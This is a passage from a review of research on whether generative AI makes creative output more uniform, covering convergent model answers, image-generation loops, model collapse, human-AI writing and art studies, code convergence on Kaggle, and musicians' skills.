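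In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that Jiang and colleagues' study had no suitable standard of comparison. It had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which would make almost any set of relevant answers look alike. From the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs had similarity scores above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. The models' answers were therefore more alike than a shared topic can explain, but the original comparison had exaggerated the effect.

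The replication also used 15 newer models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of their metaphors about time, although time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Alternatives such as a sculptor and a pickpocket often appeared in answers that listed several metaphors. When a model gave only one, it was a river 85 per cent of the time. Two users who each accept the first suggestion will therefore probably get the same metaphor.

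People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might be just as concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Earlier studies that include people suggest a real difference. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models do as well as people on standard creativity tests, or better, but that their answers vary much less. When models were asked for unrelated words, more than 90 per cent of their lists included "ocean".

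### Three years of models

Patel and colleagues also investigated whether models are becoming more alike. They tested 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of ordinary objects such as a shoe or a hammer. They divided the release dates into nine periods and measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers from different developers' models.

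| Test | Distance in the first period | Distance in the last period | Average change per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Everyday requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

Some developers released many more models than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per developer in each period. The distance fell every time on both tests. This is good evidence of the direction of the trend, and it doesn't require a human comparison because the analysis compares each period with the one before.

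The size of the trend is less certain. On everyday requests the fall was about 5%, and most visible from 2025 onwards. The fall in the alternate-uses test was much larger, but the researchers treated each model's whole list of uses as one text and did not adjust for length. If newer models write longer lists, those lists may overlap more even if the best ideas are just as varied. Each model also answered each request only once, so the study could not measure how much a single model's answers vary.

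### Pictures that drift towards lighthouses

Image generators show a similar tendency when they work without people. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes an experiment that connected two open models from 2023. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a description, LLaVA described the picture, and Stable Diffusion XL made the next picture from that new description. The loop ran for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied starting texts at each of seven levels of randomness, for 700 sequences in total.

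One sequence of pictures began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room. Most of the final pictures resembled stock photography, and common subjects included stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and grand interiors. The researchers sorted them into twelve groups, but the number depends on the sorting method, and there were more groups when each level of randomness was analysed separately. Other pairings of four image generators and four captioning models drifted in the same way. Hintze told Scimex, in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, that he mainly blamed the training data, because they reflect what people like to photograph.

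In a second experiment, reported in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), successive pictures in such a loop became quite similar within a few rounds. This shows only that each sequence settled down, since different sequences could still settle on different pictures. Hintze and colleagues' result is stronger because their sequences started differently and arrived at similar subjects.

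However, the experiment's loop gave no one a chance to reject repeated images, such as lighthouses. People also make a story more conventional when they retell it from memory in a chain, and the experiment had no human chain for comparison. It is therefore better evidence of what these models produce without human intervention than of what illustrators will make with them.

None of these experiments tested a music generator, so they cannot show whether requests for a sad piano song produce similar recordings. The same mechanisms could apply, because a model trained on recordings also learns what is common in them. Researchers could test this by collecting 50 songs per request from several generators and comparing their harmony and timbre, as Mauch and colleagues did for the charts. They would also need 50 songs that musicians wrote for the same request.

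### Training on model output

Once people publish what models produce, later models may learn from it. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model from 2022 on text, trained a new copy on its output, and repeated this for several generations. The generated text deteriorated, and rare content disappeared first. They called this model collapse.

Rare styles can disappear because a sample can miss them by chance. If 1 per cent of songs are sea shanties, a random sample of 100 songs has a 37 per cent chance of containing none (0.99 to the power of 100). A model trained only on a sample without shanties would not learn the style, and neither would later models trained only on its output.

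Developers can keep the human originals, though. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding the new output to everything collected before. In their experiments with text, images and molecules, models collapsed when the data were replaced but not when they accumulated. They also proved, for a simple mathematical model, that accumulating data keeps the error below a fixed limit however many generations follow. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), however, found in their analysis that even a small share of model output in the training data can stop a model from improving as the data grow.

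Keeping the original songs prevents shanties from vanishing, but their share can still shrink. If ten generations of models each add as many songs as people originally wrote, and none of the new songs are shanties, shanties fall from 1 per cent of the total to about 0.09 per cent. New human work would slow the decline.

Deliberate training on model output may matter sooner than this gradual process. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of the variety in its output in a single step, when it was trained on the answers of two other models.

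### Recovering variety

A model that gives similar answers to one bare request may still be capable of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked their 15 models for metaphors in several other ways, for example by telling each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Every new wording spread the embeddings more widely. Among the answers that a labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent under the strongest wordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. More answers also became hard to classify, and the study did not check whether the answers were any good.

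Changing how a program picks words has had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method meant to allow more unusual choices, and 61 per cent of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They wanted developers to address the problem in training as well, so that users would not have to find the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that nobody had shown min-p to increase variety, so its failure is little evidence of whether other methods would work.

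*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) tests a more direct method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. To find out what the model usually writes, the program first collects 12 of its answers to the same request. It then subtracts a smaller model's score for each possible next word from the larger model's score, which makes words that score highly with both models less likely. It also penalises phrases that recur in the 12 answers, and rules out very unlikely words to keep the text readable. Diversity rose by 85 to 167 per cent, depending on the task. Eleven of 16 participants were willing to use the strongest version for several tasks, compared with three for the ordinary output. But if everyone avoids the same usual answer, they could still end up sharing a new one.

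Developers can also reward variety during training, which would change the default for everyone. Chung and colleagues (2025) altered preference tuning to give more weight to good stories that differed from others written for the same prompt. A small model tuned this way produced stories about as varied as a human-written collection and about as good as GPT-4o's. Individual users cannot see a loss of collective diversity, so companies would need a reason other than user demand to do this.

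Training on particular authors changes a model's style much more than an ordinary request does. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared how well 28 trained writers and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. When the models received only instructions and examples, expert judges who did not know who had written each passage preferred the human version in 82.7 per cent of comparisons. After the models were fine-tuned on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI version in 62 per cent. Non-expert judges preferred the AI writing in both cases.

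The experiment measured quality and likeness to each author, but not variety. Still, models that can imitate 50 authors this well are not confined to a single style. But the styles they reproduce already exist, and users' work could converge if most of them chose the same few authors.

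## What happens to variety when people create with AI

Whether similar AI suggestions lead to similar works depends on what people do with them. If a chatbot offers most of its users the same metaphor for a poem, they may keep it, rewrite it, reject it or treat it as something to avoid. Researchers have studied this mainly through short pieces of writing, and to a lesser extent through digital art and computer code.

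### The story experiment of 2024

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. A randomly chosen third of the writers worked alone. Another third could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for one idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence plot summary, which the writers could read but not paste into their stories. About 88 per cent of those who could ask for an idea did so. Another 600 people then rated the stories before learning which writers had received help.

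| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

"Usefulness" here meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a publishable book. To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The increase of 0.87 on a scale of 100 was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of the unaided stories' scores. The assisted stories were also about 5 per cent closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided ones, which suggests that writers were anchoring on its plots. The assisted stories were detectably more alike, but they still differed a great deal.

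Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which a choice that benefits each person leaves the group worse off. Suppose 100 writers contribute to one magazine. If a writer uses AI, her own story gains 4 points in quality, but the magazine becomes slightly more repetitive, which takes 0.1 points from every story in it, including hers. She gains 3.9 points overall, whatever the others do. But if all 100 writers use AI, each story gains 4 points and loses 10, leaving it 6 points worse than if nobody had used AI.

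The experiment measured the benefit of AI help, but it did not test whether similar plots bored the raters, who each read about six stories. If readers don't mind a small increase in similarity, there is no dilemma. The writers also rated their own stories no higher when they had received help, so they would need praise or sales to discover that AI was worth using.

The stories were probably more alike partly because every request to GPT-4 used the same words, so a writer could not ask for a comic plot or an unhappy ending. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with 300 plots from a model that took on ten different personas. Stories based on these plots were about as varied as unaided ones, with some evidence of greater variety when each writer received a single plot. Much of the original convergence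 may therefore have come from giving everyone the same kind of help. But the researchers supplied the personas, and ordinary users may not think to do so.

### Editing the first draft

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two trials. In one, 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people wrote a short sales pitch for a digital camera. Half the participants in each trial could use GPT-5 Mini the way people normally use a chatbot, by asking for something, reading it and asking for changes. Separately, half could win a bonus for originality and the other half could earn one for technical quality.

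Among participants who had the AI, 91 per cent of the story writers and 83 per cent of the pitch writers asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up somewhere. Participants then rewrote the drafts or asked for changes, which restored much of the variety. On measures based on embeddings, the first drafts were on average 43 per cent more similar to one another than the finished AI-assisted texts were. But the finished texts were still significantly more alike than those of people without AI in 19 of 28 statistical tests.

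By the end of the story trial, measures of shared words and phrases no longer showed a clear difference between assisted and unaided stories, but the embeddings still did. Jo and Raghavan conclude that people had varied the wording while leaving the deeper narrative structure and style more uniform. This is plausible because rewording a sentence is much quicker than changing a plot, which may mean starting again. The writers had spent up to five minutes planning without AI, so having their own plan did not fully protect them from the draft's influence.

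In the pitch trial, AI users who could win the bonus for originality wrote more varied pitches than other AI users on six of seven embedding measures, though still less varied ones than people without AI. The story trial found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant, and each group had only 50 people. Pitch writers competing to be original also kept less of the AI's text. In their median pitch, 67 per cent of the three-word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87 per cent among those rewarded for quality. Writing more elaborate prompts seemed to help less. Story writers seeking the originality bonus spent up to 50 per cent longer on their prompts, with no matching gain in variety.

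Only the most original entries could win the first bonus, while everyone who met the standard could earn the second, so competition may also have encouraged people to be different. Originality came with a modest loss of technical quality, as judged by another AI model. Outside the laboratory, rewards don't always favour originality. If the song trade pays for resemblance to recent hits, as Adorno believed, songwriters have a reason to keep the AI's first draft.

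### Planning, writing, reviewing and revising

Planning a story for AI to write is a different contribution from correcting what AI has written. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, compared these roles by passing stories along chains of contributors. One contributor planned the story and the next wrote it. Then, in each of two rounds, one contributor commented on the story and another revised it. Some chains consisted entirely of people, some entirely of copies of GPT-4 Turbo, and in others people filled one role and the AI filled the rest. The 153 chains produced 427 versions of stories.

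Diversity, defined as 1 minus the average similarity between stories from the same prompt, averaged 0.53 in the all-human chains and 0.19 in the all-AI ones. Chains that gave people a single role scored in between. Two of the all-AI chains separately produced a plot about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

| Role given to people | Diversity of finished stories |
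|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Writing | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Reviewers could only give advice, which had little effect on diversity. Planners had more effect because the later AI stages tended to keep the plot and change the wording. In the all-AI chains, 44 per cent of the changes were paraphrases. Human contributors were more likely to remove parts of a story or give them a new function. Drafts that people wrote from an AI's plan were about as varied as those based on human plans, but lost more of that variety as the AI revised them. Revisers acted last, so no AI could smooth out their changes.

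Li and colleagues favour human planning because it added variety while keeping the stories about as creative as the AI's own. Raters gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35. Stories that people revised averaged 4.54, the lowest of the four mixed arrangements, but none of the differences among those four was statistically significant. Each chain had two human revisers but only one human planner, so part of the revisers' greater diversity may come from having more people involved. The evidence that planning and revising preserve more variety than reviewing is much stronger than the evidence for choosing between planning and revising.

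The reviewers in the experiment were in a similar position to someone who asks a music generator for a song, listens to it and requests a different chorus. Unlike the reviewers, she can keep asking for changes until she is satisfied. But if her comments are as easy to accommodate as theirs were, the recording may reflect little of her taste. Participants also enjoyed reviewing less than writing.

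An earlier experiment found that mixing people and AI could increase variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), groups developed stories over many rounds. The AI-only groups had the most diverse stories at first, but their diversity steadily declined. The mixed groups started at about the same level as the human groups, but their diversity grew the most and ended the highest. Li and colleagues' mixed chains never matched the all-human ones, possibly because those chains confined people to a single role, whereas people in a mixed group could keep introducing new material.

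### As more people use the same AI

These experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't, but a real population contains both. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* calculated how variety changes as the share of people using AI rises. It used 4,400 short texts, half of them stories and half hypotheses about puzzles such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one.

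If a share x of people use AI, the average difference between two texts picked at random is

D(x) = (1 − x)²D_H + x²D_A + 2x(1 − x)D_HA

Here D_H is the average difference between two unaided texts, D_A is the average difference between two AI-assisted texts, and D_HA is the average difference between one of each. The weights are the chances of picking each kind of pair. Suppose D_H is 0.6, D_A is 0.3 and D_HA is 0.7, because AI-assisted texts resemble one another but are unlike unaided ones. Diversity then rises from 0.60 to 0.62 when a fifth of people use AI, returns to 0.60 at two-fifths and falls to 0.30 when everyone uses it. A survey in the early years could therefore show more variety than before, even though the same tool would eventually halve the original variety.

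In the study, diversity fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer. It was best preserved when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the text themselves. When everyone used AI this way, the hypotheses were more varied than those written without AI, while the stories were slightly less varied. The small loss for stories agrees with Doshi and Hauser's result. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the text, less variety was preserved in both tasks.

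Replacing the single model with a mixture of five models and many personas increased diversity in most arrangements. Because the models and personas changed together, the comparison does not show which mattered more. Different companies' models often give similar answers to a bare request, so switching models without changing the request may achieve less. The mixture also worked by giving different people different help, so having four other models available would make no difference if everyone chose the same popular one.

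Most of these adoption rates come from simulations that combined assisted and unaided texts in different proportions. In a smaller study of hypotheses that used GPT-5.4, participants could choose whether to accept help. The table compares each group of about 50 people, including those who declined help, with an unaided group whose result is set at 100.

| Help on offer | Accepted (%) | Diversity | Quality | Time taken |
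|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer | 50 | 84 | 124 | 60 |
| A draft to edit | 53 | 94 | 103 | 79 |
| Ideas only | 67 | 105 | 95 | 88 |

The simulation predicted diversity of 83, 91 and 104, close to the actual results. The finished answer saved the most time and raised quality the most, but it also reduced the group's variety the most. This is the same conflict as in the magazine example, with time saved as a further reason to use AI. Still, half the participants turned down a free finished answer. A professional with a deadline might be less willing to turn it down.

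### What programmers leave to the AI

Half-hour experiments can't show what people do after years of using AI. The longest record comes from programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, between 2019 and mid-2026.

Programs that use random numbers often start from a fixed "seed" so that others can repeat the results. Programmers generally think the choice of number does not matter, but many like 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about 42 per cent of the programs with a seed used 42. By May 2026, nearly 92 per cent did.

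Burtch then compared whole programs within each contest, once by their text and once by their apparent purpose and method. The average distance between texts was steady at about 0.78 until ChatGPT's release, then fell by about 0.0017 a month, or roughly 9 per cent over three and a half years. The distance between methods did not change significantly. The text converged most in routine parts such as variable names and the commands for loading and plotting data, while the commands that call machine-learning algorithms did not converge.

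His explanation is that programmers choose the method themselves and leave the routine details to the AI. Their methods stay varied while the details drift towards a common default. The earlier field study of AI-built visual design found much the same. A songwriter who writes the melody and words but lets a model choose the drums and the mix might therefore produce a distinctive song in a familiar-sounding recording.

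The evidence about method is less clear than the overall trend suggests. Contests with more signs of AI-written code had more uniform texts, and their methods were also somewhat more alike on one of Burtch's two measures. Kaggle also gives people a strong incentive to find a better method than their rivals, whereas someone who only wants a working program may leave the method to the AI as well.

Jo and Raghavan's story trial seems to show the opposite, since the writers recovered variety in their wording but less in their narrative structure and style. The difference may lie in what people delegated and then reworked. The programmers probably kept control of the method and had little reason to rename their variables. Most story writers asked for a complete draft, and they could change its sentences more easily than its structure. Both results fit the idea that convergence persists in the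 parts people neither decide for themselves nor rework. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to delegate the plot, the wording or neither to test this directly.

### Digital artists and image generators

Visual art, unlike the writing experiments, provides a record of what the same people made before and after they adopted AI. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) analysed more than four million works by over 50,000 people on a large art-sharing website. About 5,800 of these people were known to have adopted image generators such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. Zhou and Lee compared changes in the adopters' work with changes in non-adopters' work over the same months.

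The average adopter posted about seven extra works in the month of adoption and fifteen in the next. Output then settled at a lower level, though still higher than before adoption. The share of views that led someone to mark a work as a favourite also rose, from about 2 per cent before adoption to about 3 per cent by the sixth month.

Zhou and Lee measured novelty by how much works differed from one another in subject matter and in visual features such as style.

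| Kind of novelty | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Fell | Rose |
| Visual style | Fell | Fell |

The typical picture became less original in both respects, while the most unusual subjects became more unusual. That rise was only marginally significant, but the fall in visual novelty was consistent. Burtch's explanation would predict roughly this pattern. Artists still had to tell the program what to depict, but the program did much of the work of turning the idea into an image. Many artists also used shared add-ons that reproduce a particular style, which would make their pictures more alike whatever subjects they chose.

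Adopters who explored more unusual subjects tended to gain the most favourites, whether or not their earlier work had been original. Those whose visual style was already very unusual tended to lose favourites if they pushed it further. These are correlations, and favourites reflect the taste of one website's users. Still, the pattern suggests that they rewarded new subjects more than new styles, which gave artists little reason to resist the visual convergence. Favourites were also spread more evenly among adopters than among other artists.

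### A wider frontier with more pictures inside it

It was unclear who was responsible for the rise in the most novel subjects. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed 31,076 artists on an art website from August 2021 to December 2023. Software described each picture in words and placed the description on a map of ideas. The map had five dimensions, but the method is easier to picture in two. If we stretched a rubber band around all the points, the works touching the band would be the frontier, and the area inside it would be the range of ideas explored so far.

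The adopters' frontier began to pull ahead after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, not when Midjourney appeared that February. Users could modify Stable Diffusion and share their versions, which may have helped them explore unusual subjects, but other new tools also arrived around that time.

The adopters' advantage came from making more pictures. On average, they contributed about 2.2 per cent more frontier works than similar artists without AI. When the researchers randomly discarded enough of the adopters' pictures to equalise output, the adopters contributed about 2.1 per cent fewer than those artists. It is as if an artist who used to find 5 new ideas in 100 pictures now found 6 in 150. She contributes more new ideas, but any one of her pictures is less likely to contain one.

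Among artists who adopted AI, the top tenth produced nearly 35 per cent of the frontier works before image generators arrived, and a larger share after Midjourney's release. By late 2023 their share had fallen to about 23 per cent, while among artists without AI the top tenth still produced more than 30 per cent. Artists whose earlier work had kept to a narrow range of subjects increased their output sharply and found more new ideas as a result, while those who had already explored widely hardly changed their output.

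This is good evidence against the claim that AI must shrink the range of subjects in art, but the measure doesn't capture crowding. Adding ten thousand nearly identical fantasy portraits would not move the rubber band. The frontier can therefore expand while two randomly chosen pictures become more alike, as in the earlier example of ten thousand musicians who mostly shared one style. The verbal descriptions also left out most of what makes a style distinctive, and Zhou and Lee had found that novelty in style fell on both measures.

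Zhou and colleagues regard their evidence of cause and effect as suggestive, because artists chose for themselves whether to use AI. A sudden enthusiasm for art, for example, could have led someone both to adopt the tool and to try new subjects. The website also caters to hobbyists, who may use a generator differently from illustrators working to a client's brief. And highly unusual ideas are not necessarily good.

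### Creative ability and experience with AI

Doshi and Hauser tested their writers by asking each to name ten words as different from one another as possible. With up to five ideas from AI, low scorers wrote stories that were 10.7 per cent more novel and 11.5 per cent more useful, which brought them level with the high scorers. The high scorers gained almost nothing from AI. AI therefore narrowed the gap in quality between writers, which is a separate effect from making their stories more alike.

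Jo and Raghavan found that people who had used AI more for writing tended to keep more of its text, and that those who kept more wrote less varied stories. The more experienced users' prompts were no more sophisticated than other people's. These users may have trusted the tool more, or wanted to finish sooner. If the pattern holds generally, practice with chatbots alone will not teach people to avoid the common answer.

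In Burtch's study, the most distinctive programs in each contest remained about as distinctive as before, while the more typical ones moved closer together. This suggests that people with strong habits of their own may be less affected by the tool, like the exploratory artists who hardly changed their output. A newcomer who learns with AI from the start may never form such habits, but none of these studies followed beginners long enough to find out. They also provide little evidence about professional artists, since Doshi and Hauser, like Jo and Raghavan, recruited ordinary members of the public.

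### How far this applies to music

Several producers in *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025), a user study of programs that turn text into music, worried that AI would make music more uniform. One said its training "should span a wide range of music styles". The worry had some basis, since the programs had trouble with subgenres and less common kinds of music. A producer who can't generate a convincing version of a rare style must make it by hand or settle for a common one. Settling takes less effort, which is also what made the DX7's presets so attractive.

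*Music and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed about 300 works by a more adventurous group of early adopters, most of whom used AI to help with composition or sound design and kept control of the result. Some exploited the models' errors for an uncanny effect, much as Phuture had exploited the TB-303, and others combined genres. But artists who release work as AI music have a reason to make it unusual, and 300 selected works can't represent the millions of tracks people were already generating each week. Neither study measured whether the musicians' output had become more or less varied.

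The writing experiments are an imperfect substitute for studies of music and art. Doshi and Hauser warned that people might use AI's ideas differently in images or music. Almost anyone can replace a sentence in a story, but replacing a bass line in a finished recording requires separate tracks, an instrument or editing skills. If people recover variety mainly through editing, as Jo and Raghavan's trials suggest, casual users of music generators may recover less of it than writers do. Trained musicians may recover more, because they can use one phrase from the generator and record the rest themselves.

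The appeal of using AI's output may also vary between art forms. Raters preferred GPT-4 Turbo's stories to those of ordinary people, which gives an amateur writer a reason to accept its suggestions. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, raters judged visual artists' pictures more creative than the AI's. Adding a person's idea to the prompt brought the AI's ratings close to those of non-artists. Skilled artists may therefore have less to gain from accepting a generated image, though newer generators could change that.

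Embeddings of stories also mainly capture meaning, and two songs can share a subject and a mood while sounding nothing alike. Researchers could run a comparable experiment in music by giving producers the same brief and randomly assigning them an opening idea from a generator, a full draft from it or nothing. They would then compare the finished recordings separately for melody, harmony, rhythm and timbre. If Burtch is right about delegation, producers who receive only a melody should use more varied timbres than those who receive a full recording.

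## Whether practitioners lose unaided skill

A producer who dislikes the bass line in a generated song can replace it only if she can think of another one and play or program it. The fifth premise of the homogenisation argument is that musicians who rely on tools lose such abilities. If they do, they may grow tired of a narrow style and still be unable to work in another.

### What counts as losing a skill

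Unaided skill can disappear because individuals get worse, because newcomers never learn, or because the work passes to a few specialists. Each cause requires a different measurement.

| What happens | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| A skill decays | A drummer stops practising and her timing gets worse | Test the same drummer before and after |
| Newcomers don't acquire it | A producer learns on software and never learns to drum | Compare people who trained with the tool and without it |
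| Fewer people have it | Two specialists program the sounds for 150,000 synthesizers | Count the specialists |

Testing only the people who still work in a trade can be misleading. Suppose 100 session drummers average 7 out of 10 on a test of timing. Drum machines then replace all but the best 20, who average 9. The average for working drummers rises from 7 to 9, although nobody has improved and 80 people have less reason to practise.

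Losing work is also different from losing skill. A drummer who loses session work doesn't immediately play worse, but her skill declines later if she practises less. In the 1990s the psychologists Ralf Krampe and Anders Ericsson tested younger and older pianists and found that older professionals who still practised a lot had kept most of their playing speed, while those who practised less had lost more. A tool is therefore most likely to reduce skill when it replaces practice.

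### Drummers and the unions

Most commentary on studio drummers concerns the demand for their work rather than how well they play. Flypaper's *Could the Next Questlove Be C-3PO?* says that demand for session drummers has "diminished vastly" because programmed drums are cheaper and easier to work with. This is plausible, but it is an impression rather than a count. In 2003 the producer Rick Rubin told the Los Angeles Times that anyone with a good idea for a beat could now hear a machine play it perfectly, so that "it's more about the idea than the skill". He was describing what records required, and drummers may still have played as well as ever.

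*The Vanishing Drummer?*, from Drummer's Resource, cites a book by the drum maker William F. Ludwig II, which says that sound films put 18,000 theatre and vaudeville drummers out of work in 18 months in the late 1920s. That figure is probably too high, because the American Federation of Musicians, the main musicians' union in the United States, puts the loss at about 22,000 theatre jobs over three years across all instruments. But the trade certainly collapsed. Drummers in silent cinemas had also made the sound effects, and once films had soundtracks, few people had a reason to learn how.

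Musicians' unions fought later machines for the same reason. In 1982 delegates of Britain's Musicians' Union voted for measures against synthesizers and drum machines, which they saw as a threat to members' livelihoods (Four Four, 2026). Two years later, members of the American Federation of Musicians picketed Don Lewis outside a convention centre in Oakland, California. Lewis performed alone on his Live Electronic Orchestra, a Hammond organ he had connected to several synthesizers. The union had already objected to his playing solo at a hotel that was supposed to hire at least six musicians.

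Lewis complained that the union was illegally trying to make him rejoin. An administrative judge dismissed the case in 1985, but the National Labor Relations Board found that the union had picketed him to force him to join (Poole, 1992, *National Labor Relations Board v. Musicians Union AFM Local 6*). Dalla Riva reports that Lewis won in the appeals court in 1992, too late to revive his act.

The dispute shows that musicians feared for their jobs, but Lewis was hardly deskilled. He started out playing the organ in a Denver bar with no room for a percussionist, so he used the organ's built-in rhythm machine and rewired it to play his own beats. His orchestra did the work of several players, but building and playing it took unusual knowledge of both music and electronics. Fewer people held the skill, and part of it changed from playing together to engineering.

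Drum machines changed how drummers played. Dalla Riva argues that human drummers grew more rigid as they tried to match the machines, which fits the fall in tempo variation on hit records. One of his examples is Rick Allen of Def Leppard, whose playing sounds looser in the early 1980s than later in the decade. This is a poor example because Allen lost an arm in a car crash at the end of 1984, and a specially built, partly electronic kit allowed him to continue his career.

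A drummer who learns to play exactly in time has gained a difficult skill. But if she never plays without a click track, she may lose another, such as the ability to lead a band through a gradual change of speed. Researchers could test this by turning the click off and asking drummers of different ages to speed up steadily by 5 per cent over three minutes.

### Singers, synthesizer programmers and amateur pianists

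The familiar evidence on pitch correction is again testimony. The singer Neko Case said in 2006 that an engineer in Toronto had told her that she and Nelly Furtado were the only people who had never used Auto-Tune in his studio. If he was right, nearly everyone who recorded there used it, but that doesn't show how well they could sing. Singers who expect software to correct them may practise their tuning less, or they may sing as well as before and save time on retakes. Uncorrected recordings would be the best evidence, especially if a studio had kept them for the same singers over many years. Conservatory auditions are less useful because classical singers have relied on the software much less.

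Synthesizer programming is a clearer case of newcomers not acquiring a skill. Many early synthesizers had no memory, so their owners had to set up every sound by hand. By the end of the 1980s, perhaps as few as 10 per cent of users still programmed their own sounds, but the number who did could still have risen. If all of 10,000 early owners programmed and 10 per cent of 300,000 later owners did, the number of programmers would have tripled. Most people who relied on presets had not lost the skill, because they would never have owned a synthesizer without cheap instruments.

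Piano production gives some evidence about amateur playing. American factories made more than 360,000 pianos in 1909, three years after Sousa predicted that amateur musicians would disappear, but only about 130,000 in 1929. Most of the drop came before the Depression. It may understate the decline in playing, since by the early 1920s more than half of new pianos were player pianos, which owners could operate without learning any notes. But pianos last for decades, so people can keep playing old ones while sales fall. The radio and the car also competed for families' time and money in those years. The figures fit Sousa's prediction for the piano, but amateurs did not disappear. School bands spread across the country in the 1920s, and guitar sales boomed in the 1960s.

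Standards among the best musicians seem to have risen. Andreas Lehmann and Ericsson reported in 1998 that musical prodigies of the twentieth century had played harder pieces after fewer years of training than earlier prodigies. Better teaching is the most likely reason, but recordings, which reduced the number of amateurs, may also have helped by giving pupils excellent playing to imitate.

So far, musicians have more often expressed fears about generative AI's effect on skill than measured it. Queen Mary University of London's *The Musicians Union map* lists "fewer students pursuing deep learning to become high-quality musicians" among the effects of AI. Enrolments and audition results over the next few years would show whether this is happening.

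### Creative thinking after AI help

Researchers have tested more directly what people can do after AI help ends, mostly outside the arts. An early study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), followed 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. Their scores rose while they had it, then returned to the starting level, with no lasting gain or loss, when they worked without it on the seventh and thirtieth days. Their ideas remained more alike than those of the other students. The sample was small and the chatbot is long out of date, but the result encouraged larger experiments.

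Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, ran two experiments. In one, 460 people had two minutes each to think of unusual uses for three everyday objects. Some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from the model GPT-4o, and others saw seven strategies for finding ideas. After a minute of playing the video game Snake, everyone worked alone on a new object. People who had seen ideas were about as original as those who had never had help. People who had seen strategies were less original, and their ideas remained more alike.

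In the other experiment, 640 people looked for a word that links three others, as "book" links "shelf", "log" and "worm". Those who received answers from the AI did best while they had them, but afterwards did not differ significantly from the unaided group. Those who received hints did worse afterwards, solving 10.6 percentage points fewer problems than the unaided group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6).

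The lasting similarity matters most to the homogenisation argument, because it suggests that a tool may still influence people's ideas after they stop using it. But everyone in the strategies group had learned the same brainstorming method. A human teacher who taught a class one method might make the students' ideas just as similar, and the experiment had no such class for comparison. The strategies and hints also took longer to read than the answers, so the people who read them may have been more tired. Each experiment took only 10 to 12 minutes, and participants could not ask the AI questions.

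### Doctors who already had the skill

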